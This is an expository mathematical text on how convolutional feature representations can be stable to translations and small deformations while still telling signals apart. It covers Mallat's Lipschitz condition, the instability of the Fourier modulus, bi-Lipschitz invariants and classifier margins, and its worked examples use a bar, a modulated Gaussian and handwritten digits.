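# Stability to deformations, invariance and discriminability in deep convolutional representations

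## Signals, deformations and representations

A handwritten 5 is still a 5 when it sits a few pixels further to the right, or when another writer slants it or draws a rounder belly. A program that reads digits must give the same answer for all these images. Most such programs first turn the image into a collection of numbers, called its features, and then use a classifier to pick the digit from those features. Convolutional neural networks compute the features through a long chain of simple local operations. Stéphane Mallat's *Group Invariant Scattering* (2011) began the mathematical study of how much the features can change when the image shifts or bends a little, and whether they still differ when the digits do. This study uses terms from signal processing.

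### Signals

A signal is a function f that gives a value f(x) at each position x. In a sound recording, x is a moment in time. In a grey image, x is a point in the plane and f(x) is the brightness there. A colour image has three values per point. Real images are grids of pixels, but in the theory x varies continuously, because a small bend moves most points by a fraction of a pixel.

The size of a signal is its L2 norm,

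‖f‖ = (∫ |f(x)|² dx)^(1/2),

and the theory only admits signals for which this is finite. The square ‖f‖² is the signal's energy. The distance between two signals is ‖f − h‖: subtract them point by point, square, add up, take the root. On a pixel grid this is ordinary Euclidean distance between two lists of pixel values, or raw pixel distance for short.

Convolution combines a signal f with a function g, called the filter: (f ∗ g)(y) = ∫ f(x) g(y − x) dx. At each position y, the result is a weighted sum of the values of f around y, using the same set of weights at every position.

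The Fourier transform f̂(ω) = ∫ f(x) e^(−iω·x) dx measures how much of the frequency ω the signal f contains. Some papers put a factor 2π in the exponent, which changes only constants. In an image, low frequencies carry slow changes in brightness, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Convolution with g multiplies f̂ by ĝ, so a filter passes some frequencies and suppresses others.

### Deformations and their two sizes

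To deform an image is to move its points about. A displacement field τ attaches an arrow τ(x) to every position x, and the deformed signal is

L_τ f(x) = f(x − τ(x)).

The new brightness at x is the brightness of the old image at the point reached by following the arrow back from x. If all arrows equal the same vector c, the whole picture moves by c, which is the translation L_c f. Slanting handwriting requires arrows that grow with height. For example, if a digit is 20 pixels tall and each row slides sideways by a tenth of its height above the baseline, the top moves two pixels and the bottom stays in place.

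Two numbers describe the size of τ. The displacement size ‖τ‖∞ is the length of the longest arrow. The deformation gradient ‖∇τ‖∞ measures how much the arrows differ between neighbouring points. To define it, let ∇τ(x) be the matrix of partial derivatives of τ at x, and let |∇τ(x)| be the greatest length to which that matrix can stretch a vector of length one. Then ‖∇τ‖∞ is the largest value of |∇τ(x)| over all x. The slanted digit has displacement size 2 pixels and gradient 0.1. A digit that moves 30 pixels across the page without changing shape has displacement size 30 pixels and gradient zero, because τ is constant. *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations* (Bietti and Mairal, 2017) therefore uses ‖τ‖∞ to measure the translation part of τ and ‖∇τ‖∞ to measure the deformation part.

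The gradient can also be large while the displacement is small. On a line, the ripple τ(x) = 0.1 sin(20x) moves no point by more than 0.1, but its gradient reaches 2. The map x − τ(x) has slope 1 − 2 cos(20x), which is negative in places, so the map decreases there and parts of the signal appear several times.

If ‖∇τ‖∞ < 1, two different positions x and y never take their values from the same point of the original image. Their displacements τ(x) and τ(y) differ by at most ‖∇τ‖∞ |x − y|, so after the subtraction the two points are still at least (1 − ‖∇τ‖∞)|x − y| apart. The same reasoning gives an upper limit, so the deformation multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − ‖∇τ‖∞ and 1 + ‖∇τ‖∞, as Mallat (2016) notes in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*.

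Nicola and Trapasso (2022) show in a footnote to *Stability of the scattering transform for deformations with minimal regularity* that every point of the old image appears exactly once in the new one. For any point y of the old image, the rule that sends x to y + τ(x) brings points closer together by a fixed factor, because the gradient of τ is below 1. It therefore has exactly one fixed point. This fixed point x satisfies x = y + τ(x), or x − τ(x) = y, so y appears in the new image at x and nowhere else.

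Theorems in this area usually require the gradient ∇τ to be at most 1/2, to leave some margin. *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction* (Wiatowski and Bölcskei, 2015) instead measures the matrix ∇τ by its largest entry, so the bound becomes 1/(2d) in dimension d, or 1/4 for images.

### A bar, moved and stretched

We can see how small movements of a signal's points affect raw pixel distance by using the simplest object with edges, a bright bar on a dark line. This signal f equals 1 on the interval [0, 1] and 0 elsewhere, so its norm is 1.

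Shifting the bar right by 0.1 moves it from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1.1]. The original and shifted bars differ by 1 on [0, 0.1] and [1, 1.1] and agree everywhere else, so the squared difference integrates to 0.2 and the distance is √0.2 ≈ 0.45. Stretching the original bar by 1% with its left end fixed makes it cover [0, 1.01]. The stretched bar differs from the original only on [1, 1.01], which has width 0.01, so the distance is √0.01 = 0.1.

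Both results are far too large for how little the bar changed. The shift kept the bar's shape, yet the distance between the shifted bar and the original is 45% of the original's norm. Cutting a gap of width 0.1 out of the middle of the unshifted bar splits it in two, but the distance from the original is only √0.1 ≈ 0.32. In raw pixel distance, the broken bar is therefore closer to the original than the intact, shifted bar is.

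The stretch is worse in proportion, since changing the length by 1% changed the signal by 10%. The ratio grows for smaller stretches, from 10 to 100 at a stretch of 0.01%, which changes the signal by 1%. This happens because the signal has a sharp edge. When an edge moves by δ, the energy of the difference is δ, so the distance is √δ, which shrinks much more slowly than δ.

Grohs, Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Cartoon Functions*, do the same calculation for the indicator function of [−1, 1] and find that a shift by s moves it a distance of √(2s). They also give a worse case, a signal of norm 1 supported on an interval of width s. After a shift by s, it no longer overlaps the original, so the distance between them is √2 however small s is. This is also the distance between any two unrelated signals of norm 1 that do not overlap.

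The same happens with real digits. *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition* (Simard, Le Cun and colleagues, 1998) shows a thick, slanted 9 that is closer in raw pixel distance to a thick, slanted 4 than to a thin, upright 9. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, Simard, Le Cun and Denker measured how the choice of distance affects classification. They took 16-by-16-pixel digits from US mail envelopes, stored 9,709 of them, and gave each of 2,007 new images the label of the closest stored one. The error rate was 5.9% with raw pixel distance and 2.6% with a distance that discounts small shifts, rotations, changes of scale, shears and changes of line thickness. Two people who labelled the test images by hand reached 2.5%. Part of the improvement came from discounting changes of thickness, which are not deformations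 in the sense of L_τ. When the distance did not discount them, the error rate was 3.3%.

### Representations

Simard and his co-authors changed the distance, but the other remedy is to keep Euclidean distance and apply it to feature vectors instead of the signals themselves. A representation, or feature extractor, is a map Φ from signals to feature vectors. The classifier receives Φ(f) in place of f, and the distance between two signals f and h is measured as ‖Φ(f) − Φ(h)‖.

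Φ is translation invariant if its features do not change when the signal moves: Φ(L_c f) = Φ(f) for every shift c. It is translation equivariant if the features move with the signal: Φ(L_c f) = L_c Φ(f). Wiatowski and Bölcskei call this second property covariance. Suppose a program takes a photograph of a face and computes a map that is bright wherever something looks like the corner of an eye. If the face moves ten pixels to the left, the bright spots do too, so the map is equivariant. The total brightness stays the same, so it is invariant. The total is enough to decide whether the picture contains a face, but a program that has to mark the position of each eye needs the map.

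A map is Lipschitz continuous if its output changes by at most a fixed constant times the change in its input,

‖Φ(f) − Φ(h)‖ ≤ C ‖f − h‖ for all signals f and h.

With C = 1, the map is nonexpansive, meaning that the distance between the features of two signals is at most the distance between the signals. This protects well against noise, since adding a disturbance η to f changes the features by at most ‖η‖.

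A nonexpansive map guarantees much less against deformations. For the bar that moved by 0.1, it guarantees only that the features change by no more than 0.45, the distance between the two inputs. The identity map Φ(f) = f is also nonexpansive, but it does nothing to reduce the effect of a deformation. Mallat therefore requires a second Lipschitz condition, in which the derivatives of τ replace ‖f − h‖ on the right-hand side.

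### One convolutional layer

A convolutional network builds Φ out of layers, and each layer performs three operations in turn.

A convolutional layer first convolves its input with a set of filters. In a typical network for images, each filter covers only a few pixels, perhaps 3 by 3, and responds to one local pattern, such as an edge in a certain direction. Each filter produces an output image called a feature map. Training usually sets the filter weights, but Mallat's scattering transform uses predefined filters.

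The layer then applies a pointwise non-linearity, a function ρ that acts on each value separately. The common choice is the rectifier, ρ(a) = max(0, a), which replaces negative values with zero. Another is the modulus, ρ(a) = |a|. Neither increases the difference between two numbers, so this step is nonexpansive. Without the non-linearity, several convolutional layers in a row would amount to one convolution with a bigger filter.

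Pooling then reduces the resolution by replacing each small neighbourhood with its average or maximum, or by keeping one sample out of every few. The resolution drops by a factor of S, called the pooling factor, so with S = 2 a map of 100 by 100 values becomes 50 by 50. The next layer takes these smaller maps as input, and its filters usually combine several of them.

Convolution and the pointwise non-linearity are both equivariant because they treat every position alike, so any loss of position must come from pooling or later averaging. For example, take the bar from above and a filter that subtracts from each value the value 0.1 to its left. The result is +1 on the first 0.1 of the bar, −1 on the 0.1 just past its right end, and 0 elsewhere. The rectifier removes the negative part, leaving a spike of width 0.1 that marks the bar's left edge.

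When the bar again shifts by 0.1, the spike moves by exactly its own width, so the old and new spikes do not overlap, and the change is √2 times the norm of the spike. The first two steps have therefore increased the relative change from 45% for the raw bar to 141%. Averaging over a window of width 2 then spreads the spike into a low plateau about two units long. Two such plateaus 0.1 apart coincide nearly everywhere, and the relative change drops to 26%. But averaging also makes different signals harder to tell apart, since two spikes of half the width, a short distance apart, would have produced almost the same plateau.

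### The two demands

In a representation used for recognition, features should change little when the signal moves or bends slightly. They should also differ clearly between signals from different classes, a property called discriminability. Nicola and Trapasso split the first requirement into three conditions on Φ: it should be nonexpansive, translation invariant and stable to small deformations.

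The deformations must be small because, as Bruna and Mallat (2012) point out in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, a deformation can turn a 1 into a 7. The safe amount varies between images because, as Mallat observes, a deformation that leaves one digit in its class may move another out of it.

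## Why translation invariance alone is not enough

Two handwritten 5s rarely differ only by a shift, and a representation that is exactly invariant to shifts may still preserve all their other differences. Some well-known translation-invariant representations change as much when a signal is stretched by 1% as when it is replaced by a completely different signal.

### From shifts to deformations

Small deformations seldom change what an image shows. Mallat wrote in his 2016 review that many classification problems are locally invariant to them, meaning that each image has a range of deformations that don't change its class, although nobody knows that range in advance.

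Shifts have this property too, but they are a tiny part of the family. Two numbers describe a shift of an image, and adding a rotation takes a third. A displacement field has an arrow at every pixel, so on the 16-by-16-pixel digits that Simard and his co-authors classified, it has 256 arrows of two numbers each. Smoothness makes neighbouring arrows similar, but the image can still bend in many independent ways. According to *Learning Stable Group Invariant Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2013), invariance to a small group of transformations, such as the shifts, is generally too weak because most of the variation lies outside the group.

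Extra training examples cannot easily make up for a representation that is invariant only to translation. If ten values are enough for each of the horizontal and vertical shifts, 100 copies of an image cover all the shifts. Covering twenty independent ways of bending the image, with ten values each, would take 10²⁰ copies. The representation therefore has to handle most of this variation before the classifier starts learning.

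Full invariance to small deformations would be too strong a requirement. Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Scattering* that a series of small deformations can turn one digit into another. If none of them changed the features, the first and last digits would have identical features, and no classifier using those features could tell them apart. The features must therefore be able to change a little with each deformation, by an amount that depends on its size, so that many small changes can add up to a large one.

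This leaves the question of how fast the features may change. The same limit should hold for all signals, because the designer does not know which images will come later.

### Mallat's definition

Mallat turned this into a precise condition. A translation-invariant representation Φ is Lipschitz continuous to the action of deformations if

‖Φ(f) − Φ(L_τ f)‖ ≤ C ‖f‖ (‖∇τ‖∞ + ‖Hτ‖∞)

for all signals f that vanish outside a given bounded region and all twice differentiable displacement fields τ. The constant C may depend on the region, but not on f or τ. The factor ‖f‖ is there because a brighter copy of the same image has proportionally larger differences.

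Hτ stands for the second derivatives of τ, which measure how quickly the gradient varies from place to place. A uniform 10% stretch has gradient 0.1 and second derivative zero. The ripple τ(x) = 0.001 sin(100x) also has a maximum gradient of 0.1, but its second derivative reaches 10, so the definition allows a much larger change in the features. Bruna and Mallat note that the Hτ term is negligible for smooth deformations, and Bietti and Mairal leave it out of their definition.

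The displacement size ‖τ‖∞ does not appear in the bound. Mallat starts from a standard measure of how far a deformation is from the identity, the sum of ‖τ‖∞, ‖∇τ‖∞ and ‖Hτ‖∞, and drops the first term because Φ is translation invariant. He can drop it because the deformation amounts to shifting the whole picture by c = τ(x₀), the displacement at some point x₀, and then applying the remaining displacement τ(x) − c. The shift does not change the features. The remaining displacement is zero at x₀ and at most D‖∇τ‖∞ at distance D from x₀. In a picture of limited width, the gradient therefore bounds the remaining displacement, and the constant C can absorb the width.

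Lipschitz continuity in Mallat's sense implies translation invariance. For a pure translation, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, so the features cannot change.

Many recognition systems must keep a rough record of position, so their stability bound also includes the size of the displacement, with a small weight. *Scattering Representations for Recognition* (Bruna, 2013) adds the term 2^(−J)‖τ‖∞, where 2^J is the distance over which shifts should hardly matter. Displacements much shorter than 2^J therefore add little to the bound.

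### The Fourier modulus

The Fourier transform offers an easy way to get exact translation invariance. Shifting f by c multiplies f̂(ω) by e^(−icω), which has modulus 1, so |f̂(ω)| stays the same at every frequency. The representation Φ(f) = |f̂|, divided by a constant so that ‖Φ(f)‖ = ‖f‖, is also nonexpansive, because ||a| − |b|| ≤ |a − b| for any complex numbers a and b.

The Fourier modulus is invariant to translation, but a small stretch of the signal can change it a lot. This is because stretching shifts each frequency in proportion to its value, and the modulus depends on the exact frequencies present. If a recording plays 1% too slowly, for example, a hum at 100 hertz drops by 1 hertz, but a whistle at 10,000 hertz drops by 100 hertz.

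To put numbers on this, take a wave of frequency ξ that swells and fades under a bell-shaped envelope:

f(x) = e^(iξx) θ(x), with θ(x) = e^(−x²/2).

Its Fourier transform is a bell of the same shape, centred at ξ. The displacement τ(x) = sx stretches the signal to f((1 − s)x). The gradient of τ is s and its second derivative is zero. After the stretch the wave has frequency (1 − s)ξ, so the bell has moved by sξ. Its width and height also change by a proportion of about s, which is small enough to ignore here. Two bells of this shape at distance sξ have a normalised overlap of e^(−(sξ)²/4), and therefore

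‖Φ(L_τ f) − Φ(f)‖ ≈ ‖f‖ √(2 − 2e^(−(sξ)²/4)).

For a stretch of 1%, s = 0.01, this gives:

| Frequency ξ | Movement of the bell, sξ | Change in the features | Smallest possible C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.07 ‖f‖ | 7 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.67 ‖f‖ | 67 |
| 1000 | 10 | 1.41 ‖f‖ | 141 |

At ξ = 1000 the two bells no longer overlap, and the features of the stretched signal are as far from the original features as those of an unrelated signal of the same norm. The last column is the change divided by s‖f‖, which is the smallest constant C that would satisfy Mallat's condition for that signal. No constant works for all signals. With ξ = 100,000 and a stretch of only 0.01%, the bell again moves by 10, the features again change by 1.41‖f‖, and C would have to exceed 14,000.

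Mallat's estimate for this change is |s||ξ|‖f‖, which has the right order of magnitude only while the bell moves by no more than about its bandwidth. At ξ = 10 it gives 0.1‖f‖, close to the 0.07 in the table, but at ξ = 1000 it gives 10‖f‖, which is impossible for two feature vectors whose norms are both about ‖f‖. Bruna's thesis covers the case where the bell moves by much more than its bandwidth, so that the spectra are almost disjoint and the distance is of the order of ‖f‖. The Lipschitz condition fails in both cases.

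Taking the Fourier modulus does not make this signal any more stable to the stretch. Both bells are positive functions, so the modulus leaves them unchanged, and the feature distance equals the raw distance between the original and stretched signals. That distance is large because one wavelength at ξ = 1000 is only about 0.006 long. The stretch moves the point at x = 1 by 0.01, so the crests there shift by more than a whole wavelength.

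### Alignment and autocorrelation

A more obvious way to get invariance is to move every signal to a standard position before comparing it with others. We choose an anchor point a(f) that moves with the signal, such as the point where f is largest, and shift the signal so that this point lies at zero. Two shifted copies of the same signal then become identical.

Alignment does not remove a stretch. The bar from the previous section grew from length 1 to 1.01 with its left end in place, and the signal changed by 10%. No shift brings the two bars closer, because at least 0.01 of the longer bar sticks out. Bruna and Mallat prove a general version of this. Shifting a signal does not change its Fourier modulus, and two signals are at least as far apart as their Fourier moduli, up to a constant factor that depends on the convention for the transform. So for any choice of anchor, the aligned signals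 differ at least as much as the Fourier moduli do. Under a 1% stretch, the wave with ξ = 1000 changes by at least 1.41‖f‖ for any alignment.

Alignment to a maximum is also unstable to noise, unlike the Fourier modulus. Suppose a signal has two narrow bumps far apart, one of height 1 and one of height 0.99. Noise that raises the lower bump by 0.02 makes it the higher one, so the anchor moves to it. After alignment, each signal has one bump at zero, but their other bumps lie on opposite sides. The aligned signals then differ by as much as the norm of the whole signal, although the noise was fifty times smaller than a single bump. Fichera and colleagues list alignment as unstable to both noise and deformations. If the anchor is the maximum of a filtered signal, a slight deformation can cause the same jump, because widening a bump changes the filter's response to it.

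Autocorrelation avoids the anchor. It compares the signal with shifted copies of itself:

R_f(v) = ∫ f(u) f*(u − v) du,

where the star denotes the complex conjugate. If f moves, both factors move together and R_f stays the same. But the Fourier transform of R_f is |f̂|², so autocorrelation contains exactly the information in the Fourier modulus and, as Bruna shows, has the same instability. For the bell-shaped wave, squaring makes the spectrum narrower, and a given movement costs slightly more. At ξ = 10 the 1% stretch changes R_f by about 10% of its norm, compared with 7% for the Fourier modulus, and at ξ = 1000 the change is again 141%.

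In all these cases the problem comes from high frequencies, where even a tiny stretch moves the spectrum by more than its own width. Mallat addresses this with wavelets, which are filters whose frequency bands widen in proportion to their center frequency.

### Why continuity is too weak

A less demanding requirement would be ordinary continuity, meaning that for each signal f, the features of L_τ f approach those of f as the deformation shrinks to zero. The Fourier modulus meets this requirement, since for any fixed ξ, a sufficiently small stretch changes the features by an arbitrarily small amount. But how small the stretch must be depends on the signal. At ξ = 10, a stretch of 1% changes the features by 0.07‖f‖, while at ξ = 1000, the stretch has to be a hundred times smaller to produce the same change. The identity map is also continuous in this sense, so continuity does not distinguish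 good representations from raw signals.

A rate that is the same for all signals but slower than proportional would still cause difficulties. For example, when the bar's right edge moves by δ, the signal changes by √δ. If the bar stretches from length 1 to 1.01 in a hundred equal steps, each step adds a sliver of width 0.0001 and changes the signal by 0.01, so the total path has length 1. With ten thousand steps the path has length 10, and with finer steps it grows without limit, although its two ends are only 0.1 apart.

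The slivers do not overlap, so every step is perpendicular to all the others. One simple deformation therefore moves the signal in a hundred different directions, or ten thousand, and no straight line stays close to the path. This is a problem for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. To ignore the stretch, the weights would have to be perpendicular to all of those directions.

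Under a Lipschitz bound, the features follow a path of finite length as an image is steadily stretched, and such a path has a definite direction at almost every point. Mallat's 2016 review states the general result that if Φ is Lipschitz continuous to deformations, the change in the features is, almost everywhere, closely approximated by a linear function of τ when τ is small. The deformed versions of one image then lie near a flat space, so a linear classifier with weights perpendicular to that space gives them all nearly the same output. Bruna and Mallat give this as their reason for requiring Lipschitz continuity in the published version of their paper (2013). They want the representation to linearise small deformations so that a linear classifier can handle them, and they equate linearisation with Lipschitz continuity.

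That equation is somewhat generous, since the theorem does not fix how far the flat approximation reaches. The bound does give a guarantee that needs no flatness, though. If w is the vector of weights, a deformation changes the weighted sum by at most

C ‖w‖ ‖f‖ (‖∇τ‖∞ + ‖Hτ‖∞).

An image whose sum lies further than this from the threshold keeps its label.

Bruna and Mallat measured how flat the classes are in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using features from the scattering transform, which satisfies a bound of this type. For each digit they found the average feature vector and the directions in which examples of that digit vary most, which together define a flat space. They assigned each new image to the digit whose average was closest, ignoring distance along those directions. With 40,000 training images, the best number of directions was 140 per digit. The flat space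 for the correct digit missed about 2% of the energy of the features, and the closest space for a wrong digit missed about four times as much. The 140 directions also include variation other than deformation, such as differences in the structure of the digit, so the result supports the idea of flat classes but does not isolate the effect of deformation.

### When a small deformation changes the class

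One objection is that some small deformations change an image's class. Lengthening the flag at the top of a 1 produces a 7, and limiting how much the features can change seems to blur the difference that the classifier needs.

The stability condition only limits how much a deformation can change the features, so the features of the 1 and the 7 may still differ. It also doesn't determine which deformations the classifier should ignore. In Bruna and Mallat's method, each digit has its own set of directions that the classifier ignores, so lengthening the flag can count as harmless variation among 7s and as an important difference among 1s. However, two classes connected by a small deformation cannot lie far apart in a stable representation.

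### Whether the bound must hold for every signal

The other objection is to the words "for all signals". The Fourier modulus fails because the frequency ξ can grow without limit, but a pixel grid has a highest frequency, about π per pixel. So if no point moves by more than t pixels, the signal changes by at most roughly πt‖f‖. The Fourier modulus is nonexpansive, so on such a grid it satisfies a Lipschitz bound.

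This bound is useful for small images. Stretching a 16-pixel-wide digit by 1% about its centre moves no point by more than 0.08 pixels, so the features change by at most about 0.25‖f‖. In an image 200 pixels wide, the same stretch moves the edges by a full pixel and the bound becomes 3.1‖f‖, which is uninformative because it exceeds the distance between unrelated signals. The constant doubles whenever the resolution doubles, whereas the constant in a bound that is uniform over all signals does not depend on resolution.

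Real data can be much easier than the worst case, however. Bruna and Mallat also classified 200-pixel-wide photographs of 61 materials from the CUReT collection, in which pose and lighting vary. The same type of classifier had an error rate of 17% on raw pixels, but only 1% on an estimate of the squared Fourier modulus, matching the best previously published result. Scattering features reduced the error rate to 0.2%. The Fourier features worked well here despite their instability, perhaps because the energy of most textures falls off at high frequencies, where the instability is worst.

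The instability seems to do more harm on handwritten digits. With 60,000 training images, the error rate was 4.3% on raw pixels, 1.8% with Fourier moduli computed in windows 8 pixels wide, and 0.7% with a two-layer scattering transform. Bruna and Mallat observe that the advantage of scattering over Fourier features grows with the number of training images. They attribute this to high-frequency detail, which a well-trained classifier can use only if the detail is stable. Their figures for a single wavelet layer make this explanation less certain. The error rate with one layer was 22% to 43% lower than with Fourier features, depending on the size of the training set, but this advantage did not trend upward as the set grew. The growing advantage came with the second layer, which supplies additional information about the image as well as stability.

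## What a representation must keep, and where this conflicts with stability

The map that sends every signal to the zero vector satisfies Mallat's condition with C = 0 because its features never change, so it cannot distinguish a 1 from a 7. The identity map distinguishes all signals, but it also keeps differences due only to a shift. A stability bound only limits how far the features may move, so a second requirement must specify which signals stay apart. This requirement has weaker and stronger versions, and only the stronger ones conflict with stability.

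### Grades of discriminability

A representation should at least give zero features only to the zero signal. The global average, ∫ f(x) dx, does not meet this requirement, because a signal that equals 1 on [0, 1/2] and −1 on (1/2, 1] also has integral zero. The global average also gives the same feature to all signals with equal integrals, such as the bar of height 1 on [0, 1] and a bar of height 2 that is half as long.

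Norm preservation, ‖Φ(f)‖ = ‖f‖, is a stronger requirement. If Φ is linear, it guarantees that distances are preserved, because ‖Φ(f) − Φ(h)‖ = ‖Φ(f − h)‖ = ‖f − h‖. If Φ is non-linear, the first equality need not hold, and norm preservation can guarantee very little. For example, Φ(f) = ‖f‖ is a single number, yet it preserves the norm, is invariant to shifts and is nonexpansive. It is also stable to deformations. If the gradient κ = ‖∇τ‖∞ is at most 1/2, the deformation enlarges the area of any patch of an image by a factor of at most 1/(1 − κ)², so the norm changes by at most 2κ‖f‖. This representation meets every stability requirement so far, but a classifier can use it only to sort images by overall brightness. The scattering transform also preserves the norm, for suitable wavelets, but its ability to tell images apart must come from other properties.

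A representation Φ is injective up to translation if Φ(f) = Φ(h) only when h is a shifted copy of f. The Fourier modulus preserves the norm but lacks this property. For a real signal, f(x) and f(−x) have the same Fourier modulus. In the plane, f(−x) is the image rotated by 180°, so a 6 has the same Fourier modulus as the 9 produced by rotating it.

Injectivity does not help much if the surviving differences are tiny. Blurring a signal with a Gaussian filter of width 1 multiplies its component at frequency ω by e^(−ω²/2). This factor is never zero, so the blur is invertible in principle. But a component at frequency 5 keeps only about four millionths of its size, so even slight noise can hide it. A stronger requirement is therefore that distances between features remain in some proportion to distances between the signals.

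### Bi-Lipschitz invariants

For a translation-invariant representation, the natural distance between two signals is the one that remains after the best alignment,

d(f, h) = inf over c of ‖f − L_c h‖.

By this measure, the shifted bar lies at distance 0 from the original and the broken bar at 0.32, which is the right order. Cahill, Iverson and Mixon (2023), in *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory*, look for representations that satisfy

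α d(f, h) ≤ ‖Φ(f) − Φ(h)‖ ≤ β d(f, h)

with α > 0 and β finite. Such a map is called bi-Lipschitz. The upper bound comes cheaply: a nonexpansive, translation-invariant map has β = 1, because one may align the signals before comparing them. The difficulty lies in the lower bound α.

The ratio β/α is the distortion of Φ. For a linear map, it is the condition number of the matrix, as Blum-Smith, Derksen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating the Euclidean distortion of an orbit space*. If the distortion is 1.5, the stored image whose features are closest to those of a new image is at most 1.5 times as far from the new image, after alignment, as the closest stored image is.

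Bi-Lipschitz invariants exist on a finite grid of pixels whose shifts wrap around at the edges. However, Cahill and colleagues prove that they cannot be differentiable at any signal that some non-trivial shift leaves unchanged, such as a uniformly grey image or regular stripes. This rules out smooth formulas such as the autocorrelation. Near the zero signal, the autocorrelation shrinks with the square of the brightness, so two signals at distance 0.01 can have features only about 0.0001 apart. Non-differentiable functions such as the modulus or the maximum avoid this problem.

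One construction that works is the max filter, which slides a template across the image, takes the inner product at each position and keeps the largest. A convolutional network does the same when it applies a filter and then takes the maximum over the whole feature map. Cahill, Iverson and colleagues (2026) report in *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory* that, for signals with d values and a finite group of transformations, almost any choice of 2d templates gives a bi-Lipschitz map. For a 16-by-16-pixel digit, that means 512 templates. Balan and Tsoukanis (2023), in *G-Invariant Representations using Coorbits*, study a larger family of maps, which may keep inner products of other ranks besides the largest. They prove that, for finite groups, any injective map in this family is bi-Lipschitz.

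The smallest possible distortion depends heavily on the transformation that Φ must ignore. If the order of a list of numbers does not matter, sorting the list removes the order with distortion 1, the lowest possible value. If f and −f count as the same signal, the smallest possible distortion is √2 ≈ 1.41. Max filters alone achieve about 1.66, and a suitable linear map after them brings the distortion as close to √2 as desired. Blum-Smith and colleagues quote a general upper bound for finite groups, but it is far too large to be useful for wrap-around shifts of an image. For the 256 shifts of a 16-by-16 image, the bound is about 48 million.

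Das and Rosendal (2026), in *A sphere obstruction for the Hilbert shift quotient*, prove that no translation-invariant map of signals on an infinite line or plane into a space with Euclidean distance is bi-Lipschitz, even if the feature vectors have infinitely many entries. Their proof, which they also checked by computer in the language Lean, relies on the shape of the space formed by treating all shifts of a signal as one point.

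A circle is a simple example of the difficulty. If distances are measured along the arc, any placement of the circle in Euclidean space has distortion at least π/2, because the straight line between two opposite points is shorter than the arc. Distortion can be much larger for flat tori, which are spaces with many such loops. Subhash Khot and Assaf Naor showed that it is at least a fixed multiple of √n for some n-dimensional flat tori.

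Das and Rosendal find these tori among signals. They place a bump on an n-dimensional grid and move its centre continuously. Moving the centre a whole grid step in any of the n directions produces a shifted copy of the starting signal, so up to translation each direction gives a closed loop. They write the grid out as a single line, much as row 3, column 7 could become position 307, and leave enough room between rows that different shifts can't be confused. This preserves the aligned distances within any finite collection of such signals to within an arbitrarily small error. Signals on a line therefore contain close copies of finite pieces of tori of every dimension, and no finite distortion suffices for all of them.

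Cahill, Iverson and Mixon had already shown that, as finite grids get larger, the distortion cannot stay below its value on the infinite line. Since that value is infinite, the best possible distortion for wrap-around shifts grows without limit. These results do not give the rate of growth.

### Where deformation stability sets the limit

Mallat's stability condition rules out a positive lower Lipschitz bound. The wave with frequency 1000 from the previous section changes by about 1.41‖f‖ under a 1% stretch, whatever the alignment. With a lower bound α, the features must change by at least 1.41α‖f‖. Under the stability condition, they can change by at most 0.01C‖f‖, so C must be at least 141α. As with the Fourier modulus, the factor 141 grows without limit as the frequency increases, so α must be zero if C is finite.

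Injectivity up to translation, however, is compatible with deformation stability, as max filters show. Let the template h be smooth and zero outside a bounded region. Deforming f slightly has the same effect on its inner product with h as deforming h slightly the other way, apart from a small change in area. Because h is smooth, the deformation changes the max filter by at most C_h‖f‖‖∇τ‖∞ for signals in a bounded region. The constant C_h is large when h has fine detail.

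We can build Φ from an infinite list of smooth templates that comes arbitrarily close to every signal, multiplying each max filter by a weight so small that the squares of all the constants have a finite sum. Φ is then translation invariant, Lipschitz continuous and stable to deformations.

The representation is also injective up to translation. Suppose f and g have the same features. Taking templates that approach f, we find that the largest inner product of g with a shift of f is ‖f‖². Taking templates that approach g, we find that it is also ‖g‖². The norms are therefore equal, and d(f, g)² = ‖f‖² + ‖g‖² − 2‖f‖² = 0, so g is a shifted copy of f.

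Stability therefore requires Φ to make some differences between signals very small, but it doesn't require Φ to merge any two signals that aren't shifts of each other. In this construction, the weights on finely detailed templates have to shrink, which also shrinks the features that record fine detail.

### The price of a margin

A classifier needs a margin, meaning that features from different classes stay at least some distance m apart. It rarely needs proportionate distances between all signals. Signals within a class may merge, which usually helps. Unlike the other grades, a margin depends on the task, because someone has to define the classes.

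Suppose that f and L_τ f belong to different classes, like a 1 and the 7 that results from lengthening its flag. Write K(τ) for the size of the deformation, which is ‖∇τ‖∞ + ‖Hτ‖∞ in Mallat's condition. A linear classifier gives each signal the score ⟨w, Φ(f)⟩ + b, and we want it to score f as +1 and L_τ f as −1. Subtracting the two scores gives

2 = ⟨w, Φ(f) − Φ(L_τ f)⟩ ≤ ‖w‖ C K(τ) ‖f‖,

and therefore

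‖w‖ ≥ 2 / (C K(τ) ‖f‖).

With C = 1, K(τ) = 0.02 and ‖f‖ = 1, the weights must have norm at least 100. A disturbance of size 0.01 in the features can then change the score by 1, from +1 to the threshold at 0. Any other classifier that separates the two feature vectors has the same problem, because they are at most 0.02 apart and its boundary must cross the straight line between them within 0.01 of one of the two.

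This is the worst case, in which the disturbance points along w. Random noise changes the score less. If a disturbance of size 0.01 spreads evenly over 1,000 features, its component along w is typically about 0.0003, so the score changes by only 0.03. The problem also shrinks quickly for larger deformations. If no deformation smaller than K = 0.5 changes the class, the bound allows weights of norm 4, and the features may tolerate disturbances of up to 0.25.

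Dividing all of a representation's features by ten lowers its stability constant from 1 to 0.1, but it also reduces the distance between the classes by a factor of ten. The classifier then needs weights ten times as large, and with them it makes exactly the same decisions as before. The effect of noise already in the image shrinks by the same factor as the features, but noise that enters later, such as rounding error in the features, does more harm.

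A stability constant is therefore meaningful only relative to the separation between classes. A network with C = 1 and a margin of 0.5 is preferable to one with C = 0.1 and a margin of 0.01, because its constant is ten times larger but its margin is fifty times larger. Requiring Φ to be nonexpansive limits its scale only from above, so Φ can still be scaled down to reduce C, which shrinks the margin by the same factor. Distortion and the relative stability R_f that researchers measure in trained networks are both ratios, so rescaling Φ does not change them.

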